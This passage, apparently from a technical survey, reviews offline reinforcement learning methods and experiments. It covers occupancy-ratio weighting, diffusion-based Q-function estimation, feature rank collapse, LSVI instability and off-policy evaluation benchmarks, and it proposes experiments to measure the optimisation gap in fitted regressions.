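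To estimate the weights, van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, run a second fixed-point iteration. Each round takes the logged pairs with their current weights, moves them one step forward under π, and mixes the result with the starting distribution in the proportions β and 1−β. It then fits a new ratio of the form e^g, scaled to have mean 1 over the data, by minimising

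ln(mean of e^g over logged pairs) − (1−β)(mean of g over starting pairs) − β(weighted mean of g over next pairs).

With unlimited data, the minimiser is the ratio in the class closest to the new distribution in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. An exact round multiplies the KL divergence from the true visits by at most β, because applying the same transition to two distributions cannot increase their divergence and mixing both with the same starting distribution shrinks it. The fit and the contraction both use KL divergence, so the class only has to contain the true ratio. In the two-state example, a single round starting from equal weights gives the correct values, 0.05 and 1.95.

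The method requires the true ratio to be bounded and positive wherever there are data. The error bound grows as the smallest ratio approaches zero, and that ratio can be of order 1−β, as in state 1. The combined theorem also uses a separate dataset for the weights and assumes exact minimisation in both iterations. If the data lack some state-action pairs that the policy visits, a modified version of the method counts only the visits before the first missing pair, which gives a lower bound on the policy's value when rewards are non-negative.

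Guarantees that assume realizability of the ratio instead of completeness do not contradict the lower bounds. Foster and colleagues point out that a class of weight functions containing the ratio may have to be prohibitively large when little is known about the environment, as in their construction. There, the states visited after action 2 depend on which states are planted, so the class would again need a ratio for every possible set of planted states.

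Van der Laan and Kallus tested estimated weights on a version of CartPole that restarts after each failure, using 50 datasets of 25,000 transitions. Weighting reduced the mean absolute error of the value estimate by only 14%, from 6.00 to 5.15, though it did better on 44 of the 50 datasets. On small artificial problems with exact weights, weighting prevented divergence altogether.

### Learning the dynamics first

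Another approach is to learn the reward and transition distributions and then solve for Q⋆ in a single fit. Chen and Jiang had already shown that realizability, the condition that a class of candidate models contains the true one, is enough for model-based learning. *Offline Deep Q⋆ Estimation with Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) applies the model-based approach to deep networks. A diffusion model learns a distribution by adding Gaussian noise to examples and training a network to reverse the process. Here the examples are rewards and next states, and the network also receives the current state and action.

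The method uses three independent batches of data.

1. Train one diffusion model for rewards on n_r transitions and another for next states on n_x transitions.
2. For each of n further state-action pairs, generate m rewards and m next states.
3. Find the network Q that minimises the average of (T̂Q − Q)² over these pairs, where T̂Q is the mean generated reward plus γ times the mean of maxₐ Q over the generated next states.

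Averaging over m next states divides the unwanted variance term by m. The proof compares the fitted network only with a network close to Q⋆, because there are no intermediate targets to approximate.

Let d_s and d_a be the numbers of state and action variables, and α the smoothness of the reward and transition densities. If the diffusion models are accurate enough, the expected error of the Q-function is of order

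n^(−α/(d_s+d_a+2α)),

ignoring logarithms. This is the rate for the value stage alone. It requires n_x to be at least of order n^((2d_s+d_a+2α)/(d_s+d_a+2α)), because the model of next states has to learn a density in 2d_s + d_a variables. With four state variables, one action variable, α = 2 and a million transitions for the value stage, n_x has to be about 460 million. For a total budget of N transitions, divided among the batches in fixed proportions, the rate is

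N^(−α/(2d_s+d_a+2α)).

The paper's conclusion gives exponents twice as large as these, which are correct only for the squared Bellman error. In the example, halving the error takes about 23 times as much data at the value-stage rate and 91 times as much at the total-budget rate. The omitted factor (ln N)^9.5 is about 70 billion for a million transitions.

Chen and colleagues also prove that no estimator can do better than order N^(−α/(d_s+d_a+2α)) on every MDP with densities of this kind. Their total-budget rate does not reach this bound. They describe their rate as better than the n^(−α/(d_s+d_a+4α)) rate of an earlier deep policy-iteration method, but that comparison uses their value-stage rate. Their total-budget rate is slower than the earlier method's whenever d_s exceeds 2α.

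The paper emphasises that its analysis does not assume completeness. Its density assumptions nevertheless imply an approximate form of it, because smooth densities make every Bellman image smooth, as under Besov closure. The densities must also be bounded away from zero, so any action can lead anywhere in the state space. Together with the paper's concentrability condition, this lower bound implies Xie and Jiang's stronger coverage condition and excludes the construction by Foster and colleagues. LSVI's closure condition would also hold under these assumptions, and its one-step rate depends only on d_s + d_a. The paper's slower total-budget rate therefore appears to come from learning the whole transition distribution, whereas LSVI needs only averages under it.

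The theorems define the networks in both diffusion models and the final Q-network as exact global minimisers of their training losses. The analysis also "assumes access to the exact maximization operator" over continuous actions. An optimisation gap of η in the last fit adds at most 2√(κη)/(1−γ) to the bound on the value error, or 40√η when κ = 4 and γ = 0.9.

Noise in the targets hides η in the LSVI regressions, but averaging removes most of that noise in the last fit, so a network close to Q⋆ has a loss near zero. A small training loss therefore shows that η is small, even if the minimum is unknown. The same check does not work for the diffusion models, because their training losses contain noise that no network can predict.

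Chen and colleagues compared their method with three others: deep FQI; MABO, which minimises the Bellman error against a second function class; and MOPO, which learns a model and penalises uncertain predictions. The table gives average rewards over three random seeds, and higher is better.

| Test | Diffusion-based method | MABO | MOPO | Deep FQI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −177.1 | −206.4 | −232.4 | −212.9 |
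| Swimmer | 71.9 | 39.3 | 35.0 | 30.9 |
| Sepsis treatment | −5.33 | −5.92 | −5.88 | −6.69 |

Pendulum and Swimmer are simulated control tasks with data from a random policy. Their deterministic dynamics violate the density assumptions, so the theorems do not cover them. The sepsis test used hospital records of 5,000 patients (about 85,000 transitions), with nine treatments and a reward equal to the negative of the patient's next organ-failure score. The clinicians' policy scored −5.59 and random treatment −8.27. A simulator trained on patient records predicted these scores, so they do not show that the learned policy would help real patients. Deep FQI came last in two of the three tests, but the methods differ in their models, losses and training, so the comparison does not isolate how much of its deficit came from a lack of completeness.

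## Experiments that separate the sources of error

A comparison between complete methods, like the tests of the diffusion-based estimator, cannot show which error caused a poor result. That requires an experiment that varies one source of error and keeps the others fixed. The choice of measurement also matters. Training loss can test the attainable-minimiser assumption directly, but only if the minimum over the class is known, because η is the difference between the two. Bellman error on held-out data also includes approximation and statistical error. The return of the final policy reflects all the errors at once and also depends on the gaps between action values.

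Noise in the targets makes the raw training loss hard to interpret. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the expected loss into a fitting error and the variance of the targets, which can grow as the learned policy moves away from the logged one. Suppose the targets for a given state and action have a standard deviation of 1 under the logged policy, and switching to the new policy changes them by an amount with a standard deviation of 5. The variance of the new targets is then at least (5 − 1)² = 16, so even a perfect fit has an expected loss of 16 or more. A change of policy can therefore raise the loss while η stays at zero.

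Held-out Bellman error has the same problem when a log contains only one next state per state-action pair. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) calls this difficulty double sampling.

### Replacing one approximation at a time

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) avoided both problems by using eight small tasks, including mazes, a pendulum and a car on a hill, for which they could compute Bellman images exactly. They compared three versions of LSVI. The exact version fits the network to the true Bellman image at every state-action pair. The sampled version uses observed transitions instead, and the replay version also stores old transitions and draws from them. The researchers used networks with two hidden layers and measured exact Bellman errors, distances from Q⋆ and policy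 returns, but not η.

The exact version has no statistical error. With small networks, its solution was often much further from Q⋆ than the best approximation those networks could represent. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the intermediate targets, which the network also has to represent, and describe the difference as roughly the inherent Bellman error. The difference can also include an optimisation gap, because the network still has to be trained to fit the exact targets. Larger networks came closer to Q⋆ and earned higher returns.

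Values diverged in only 0.9% of the experiments with networks. The paper's appendix contains an argument that unbounded divergence is impossible for linear classes when the data cover every state-action pair. The two-state example in the previous section is a counterexample, because its data cover both states and the weight still diverges. The argument requires a fixed bound on the error of every regression, but in that example the errors grow with the values. The low rate of divergence is therefore an empirical result for these problems and networks and does not follow from the appendix's argument.

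Fu and colleagues studied sampling error by saving the sequence of Q-functions from one run and refitting each with different amounts of data, so every comparison used the same targets. More data lowered the exact Bellman error on the states the policy visits, and sampling from the replay memory lowered it further, even though much of that data came from older policies. Large networks overfitted but still produced better policies than small ones.

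Another experiment slowed down the targets by replacing T⋆Q with αT⋆Q + (1−α)Q. For γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the guaranteed contraction factor per round rises from 0.99 to 0.999, so the same reduction in error can take about ten times as many rounds. In most cases the ordinary update, α = 1, learned fastest and reached the highest returns. Slower targets helped slightly with the two smallest networks, which had 4 and 16 units per layer. Moving targets were therefore a minor problem compared with small networks and limited data.

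Which transitions were emphasised had a larger effect. In the replay version, networks with 16 units per layer reached 18% of the expert's return, and networks with 64 units reached 23%. Prioritised replay, which draws transitions with large errors more often, raised these figures to 42% and 49%. Weighting all state-action pairs equally did well in the exact version but gave only 19% and 25% in the replay version. These tests do not reproduce the gaps in coverage of a fixed log, because the learner either was given the whole problem or collected new data as it went.

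### Loss of feature rank

The last hidden layer of a network computes features, and the output is a linear function of them. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that networks gradually use fewer of these features when they train by bootstrapping, that is, on targets built from their own earlier predictions. They measured this with the effective rank, the smallest number of singular values of the feature matrix whose sum is at least 99% of the total. If the singular values are 10, 5, 0.1 and 0.02, the effective rank is 2, although the matrix has rank 4.

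On fixed datasets from Atari games, the effective rank often fell to between 20 and 100 for networks with 512 features, and returns generally fell with it. Four times as much data did not prevent the decline. In a small maze problem, the rank also fell when every regression started from new random weights, so damage carried over in the weights cannot fully explain the decline. FQE, which evaluates a fixed policy, showed the same decline, so it can happen without changes of policy. The rank did not collapse in networks trained on observed sums of rewards, without bootstrapping.

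Kumar and colleagues also measured the network's error in fitting its current targets, which is close to the training loss. In the game Seaquest, this error rose as the rank fell. A growing η could explain the increase, but the targets also changed during training, so the lowest attainable loss may have risen too.

One of their two theoretical models shows how incomplete training can cause such a loss. It treats the network as a kernel method that stops early in each regression and reproduces only a fraction g/(c+g) of each component of the target, where g is the kernel's eigenvalue for that component and c > 0 represents early stopping. Consider a single state that always returns to itself with a reward of 1. For γ = 0.99, its true value is 100. If each regression reproduces 99% of its target, the value converges to 0.99/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50. If each reproduces only half, it converges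 to about 1. Roughly halving the fraction reproduced in each regression therefore reduces the final value by a factor of about 50, which is why components that the network learns slowly almost disappear.

This example also shows that an optimisation gap can cause as much error as the evaluation bound predicts. At a value of 50, the 99% fit misses its target by about 0.5. With values scaled to at most 1, that is an η of only 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, yet the value is wrong by half of the possible range. The actual error matches the bound because every regression here errs in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel.

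In the kernel model, training longer in each regression should help because c approaches zero. In the maze experiments, however, the collapse was worse with 200 gradient steps per regression than with 10. The second model, a network of several linear layers, explains this result. Its large singular values grow faster than its small ones during gradient descent, so longer training makes the features more unequal.

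Kumar and colleagues then added a penalty on the difference between the squares of the largest and smallest singular values. On small fixed datasets it improved DQN in all 16 Atari games, with a median gain of 74.5%, and conservative Q-learning in 11, with a median gain of 14.1%. When agents collected their own data, the penalty raised the median return of Rainbow, an extension of DQN, by 20.6% but lowered DQN's by 11.5%. Kumar and colleagues say the penalty addresses a symptom and not the root cause. *AdamO* makes a related correction directly to the weights, because a penalty inside the loss distorts the running averages that the Adam optimiser uses to scale its steps. Its stability analysis covers how errors feed back through bootstrapped targets, not whether the optimiser reaches the minimum of a single regression.

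### Exact regressions on learned features

Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, removed almost all optimisation error. They trained networks by ordinary online reinforcement learning on six simulated control tasks and took the final policy as the one to evaluate. They used the frozen last hidden layer as the features for linear LSVI. Each regression had a closed-form solution, which differed from the least-squares minimiser only by the small gap that the ridge penalty causes. The features came from a value network for the policy under evaluation, so they should represent its values well.

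Every dataset contained a million transitions from the target policy, to which the researchers added data from random or weaker policies. They chose the ridge penalty that gave the smallest true error, which is impossible in practice. They measured the root-mean-square error of the predicted values at 100 states, not training loss or policy return. The table shows means and standard deviations over five repetitions for least-squares temporal difference (LSTD), which solves directly for the fixed point of linear LSVI.

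| Random transitions added | Error on Hopper (average value 321) | Error on Walker2d (average value 337) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 ± 1.1 | 13.9 ± 11.2 |
| 0.5 million | 9.4 ± 3.8 | 32.7 ± 11.1 |
| 1 million | 13.2 ± 2.8 | 45.6 ± 17.1 |
| 2 million | 16.9 ± 2.8 | 67.8 ± 24.8 |

Adding data made the estimates worse, although the target policy's own transitions remained in the dataset. Lower coverage probably does not fully explain this. With two million random transitions, the target policy's data still make up a third of the total, so κ rises by at most a factor of three. If the one-step errors stayed the same, the general bound would rise by at most a factor of √3 ≈ 1.7, but the measured errors rose by factors of 7.7 and 4.9. The one-step errors probably grew too, because features learned for one policy need not represent Bellman images at states that policy never visits.

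LSTD does not iterate, so its errors cannot come from a diverging sequence. When LSVI used data from weaker policies, however, some errors grew exponentially from round to round. The final error exceeded 1,000 in 9 of 24 combinations of task and weaker policy. It was smaller than the difference in value between the two policies in only 5, four of them on HalfCheetah.

The paper proves that LSVI is stable without completeness if the class is realizable and the mean square of every linear function at the next state-action pairs is less than 1/γ² times its mean square at the logged ones. At γ = 0.99, this allows an increase of only 2%. The error grew exponentially in a noiseless simulation with 100 random features and 200 transitions, even though the true values were exactly linear. Better optimisation cannot fix any of these failures, although a network that kept learning its features might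 behave differently.

### Neural FQE in benchmarks

*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) compared 33 evaluation methods in eight environments, with tables, linear functions or networks as the function class. FQE came within 10% of the best method's error in 23.7% of the conditions, the highest share among methods that estimate values or visit ratios directly. Using MAGIC to combine FQE with importance weights raised the share to 30.0%. In Enduro, an Atari racing game with episodes of 1,000 steps, none of the direct methods convincingly beat the average return in the log.

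Voloshin and colleagues also write that with function approximation "convergence is typically not attainable" for iterative methods such as FQE. Practitioners therefore have to choose a stopping threshold, and they have no reliable offline validation signal for choosing it. The reported performance of neural FQE thus depends on the stopping rule as well as the function class.

*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) made the tests harder and separated good coverage from poor coverage. One group of tasks uses broad data and policies learned from that data. The other uses D4RL datasets and separately trained policies, which may visit quite different states. Each task has 10 to 96 policies, and the benchmark measures both a method's absolute error and how well it ranks the policies. A method that overestimates every policy's value by 100 has a large absolute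 error but still identifies the best policy.

The benchmark includes two neural versions of FQE that differ in both loss function and parametrisation, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the loss. One comes from *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), whose algorithm runs a fixed number of updates on small batches without checking whether a regression has reached its minimum.

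On D4RL data, *State-Action Similarity-Based Representations for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) plotted FQE's error against the number of gradient steps over 20 trials. FQE diverged in several settings, including Hopper and Walker, where its relative error rose far above 1. Clipping prevented divergence but left the estimates unstable. The paper's method, which first learns representations that place similar state-action pairs close together, remained stable. This agrees with Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues' finding that the representation can matter more than the accuracy of each fit.

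*Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* (2026) measured the prediction error of trained value networks by comparing their predictions at 128 held-out state-action pairs with average returns over 64 simulated runs, using eight random seeds on one puzzle task. Across six levels of change to the action, the disagreement between two networks had a rank correlation of 0.943 with the prediction error, meaning only one neighbouring pair of levels was out of order. Disagreement may be a useful warning sign, but it does not measure η, because two networks can both reach the minimum training loss and still disagree about actions that the data do not contain.

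### Does a lower regression loss give a better policy?

The clearest test keeps the data and the network class fixed and varies only the amount of training. In the replay experiments by Fu and colleagues, an intermediate number of gradient steps gave the best returns. Too few steps slowed learning, while too many led to overfitting. They also trained each regression to convergence and then went back to the intermediate network with the lowest exact Bellman error or the highest return. Both rules modestly improved the final policies. An earlier network normally has a higher training loss than the converged one, so a positive η helped in these tests.

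So lowering the regression loss improves the policy while the network is underfitting, but can make the policy worse once the network begins to fit noise. This is consistent with the theorems about exact minimisers, which limit the function class so that its minimiser cannot fit much noise. But when a large network is trained on a small dataset, better optimisation may move it away from the behaviour those theorems describe.

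A lower Bellman error does not reliably indicate more accurate values either. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) trained value networks on a million transitions from the target policy. Minimising the Bellman error directly gave the lowest Bellman error, followed by FQE and then by regression on observed returns. However, direct minimisation had a higher average value error than FQE.

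A constant bias can make the value error much larger than the Bellman error. If every value is 100 too high and γ = 0.99, the two sides of the Bellman equation differ by only 1. Independent random errors of +1 or −1 also give an average absolute Bellman error of about 1, but the value error is then only 1. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, at this γ, an average Bellman error of 1 over the policy's visits allows an average value error anywhere between about 0.5 and 100. If the dataset lacks a state-action pair that the policy visits, the Bellman error on the data can be zero while the value error is arbitrarily large. They measured Bellman error and value error, but not how far a regression's loss was from its minimum.

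A policy can be good even when its value estimates are inaccurate. In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) removed bootstrapping and trained networks on fixed value targets deliberately set too low. The networks controlled a two-jointed robot arm, with four shoulder positions for training and others for testing. When the reductions in the targets preserved the task's rotational symmetry, test return stayed close to optimal above a certain level of pessimism, even with targets too low by ten times the maximum return, but returns fell as the reductions grew if they broke the symmetry. They measured returns over 50 random seeds and did not measure training loss, but networks could fit both sets of targets closely and still produce different policies.

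### How to measure the optimisation gap

None of these studies reports η for a trained network, because the lowest loss that the network class allows was unknown in each case. A researcher could measure η by using targets with a known minimum loss. This would involve taking a saved network from an LSVI run, labelling all the logged state-action pairs with its outputs, and training a new network of the same class from random weights. The minimum loss is then zero, so any loss left after training is η. This works on real logs and needs no simulator.

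A function that training has found once may be unusually easy to find again, so the test should also use labels from networks with other weights. Adding noise to the labels would make the test more realistic. The minimum loss is then unknown, but it cannot exceed the loss of the network that produced the labels. If the new network has a higher loss, the difference is a lower bound on η.

One could test how η affects the policy using two-layer networks with weight decay, because a convex solver finds the global minimum of their penalised objective. With two state variables and a separate network for each action, 100 transitions per action allow at most 9,902 activation patterns, few enough for the convex problem to include them all. The experiment would fit the same targets once with the convex solver and once with gradient descent, using the same data, penalty and sufficiently wide network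 class. It would record the difference in the objective between the two fits, continue LSVI separately from each, and compare the returns of the final policies in a simulator.

Repeating the experiment with exact Bellman images as targets would separate optimisation error from noise in the targets. If the convex solver gave better policies with exact targets but worse ones with sampled targets, gradient descent's advantage would come from fitting less of the noise. If the solver gave better policies in both cases, the optimisation gap would itself be a cause of poor decisions. For the results to be comparable with the theory, the experiment would have to resolve gaps as small as the evaluation bound requires.
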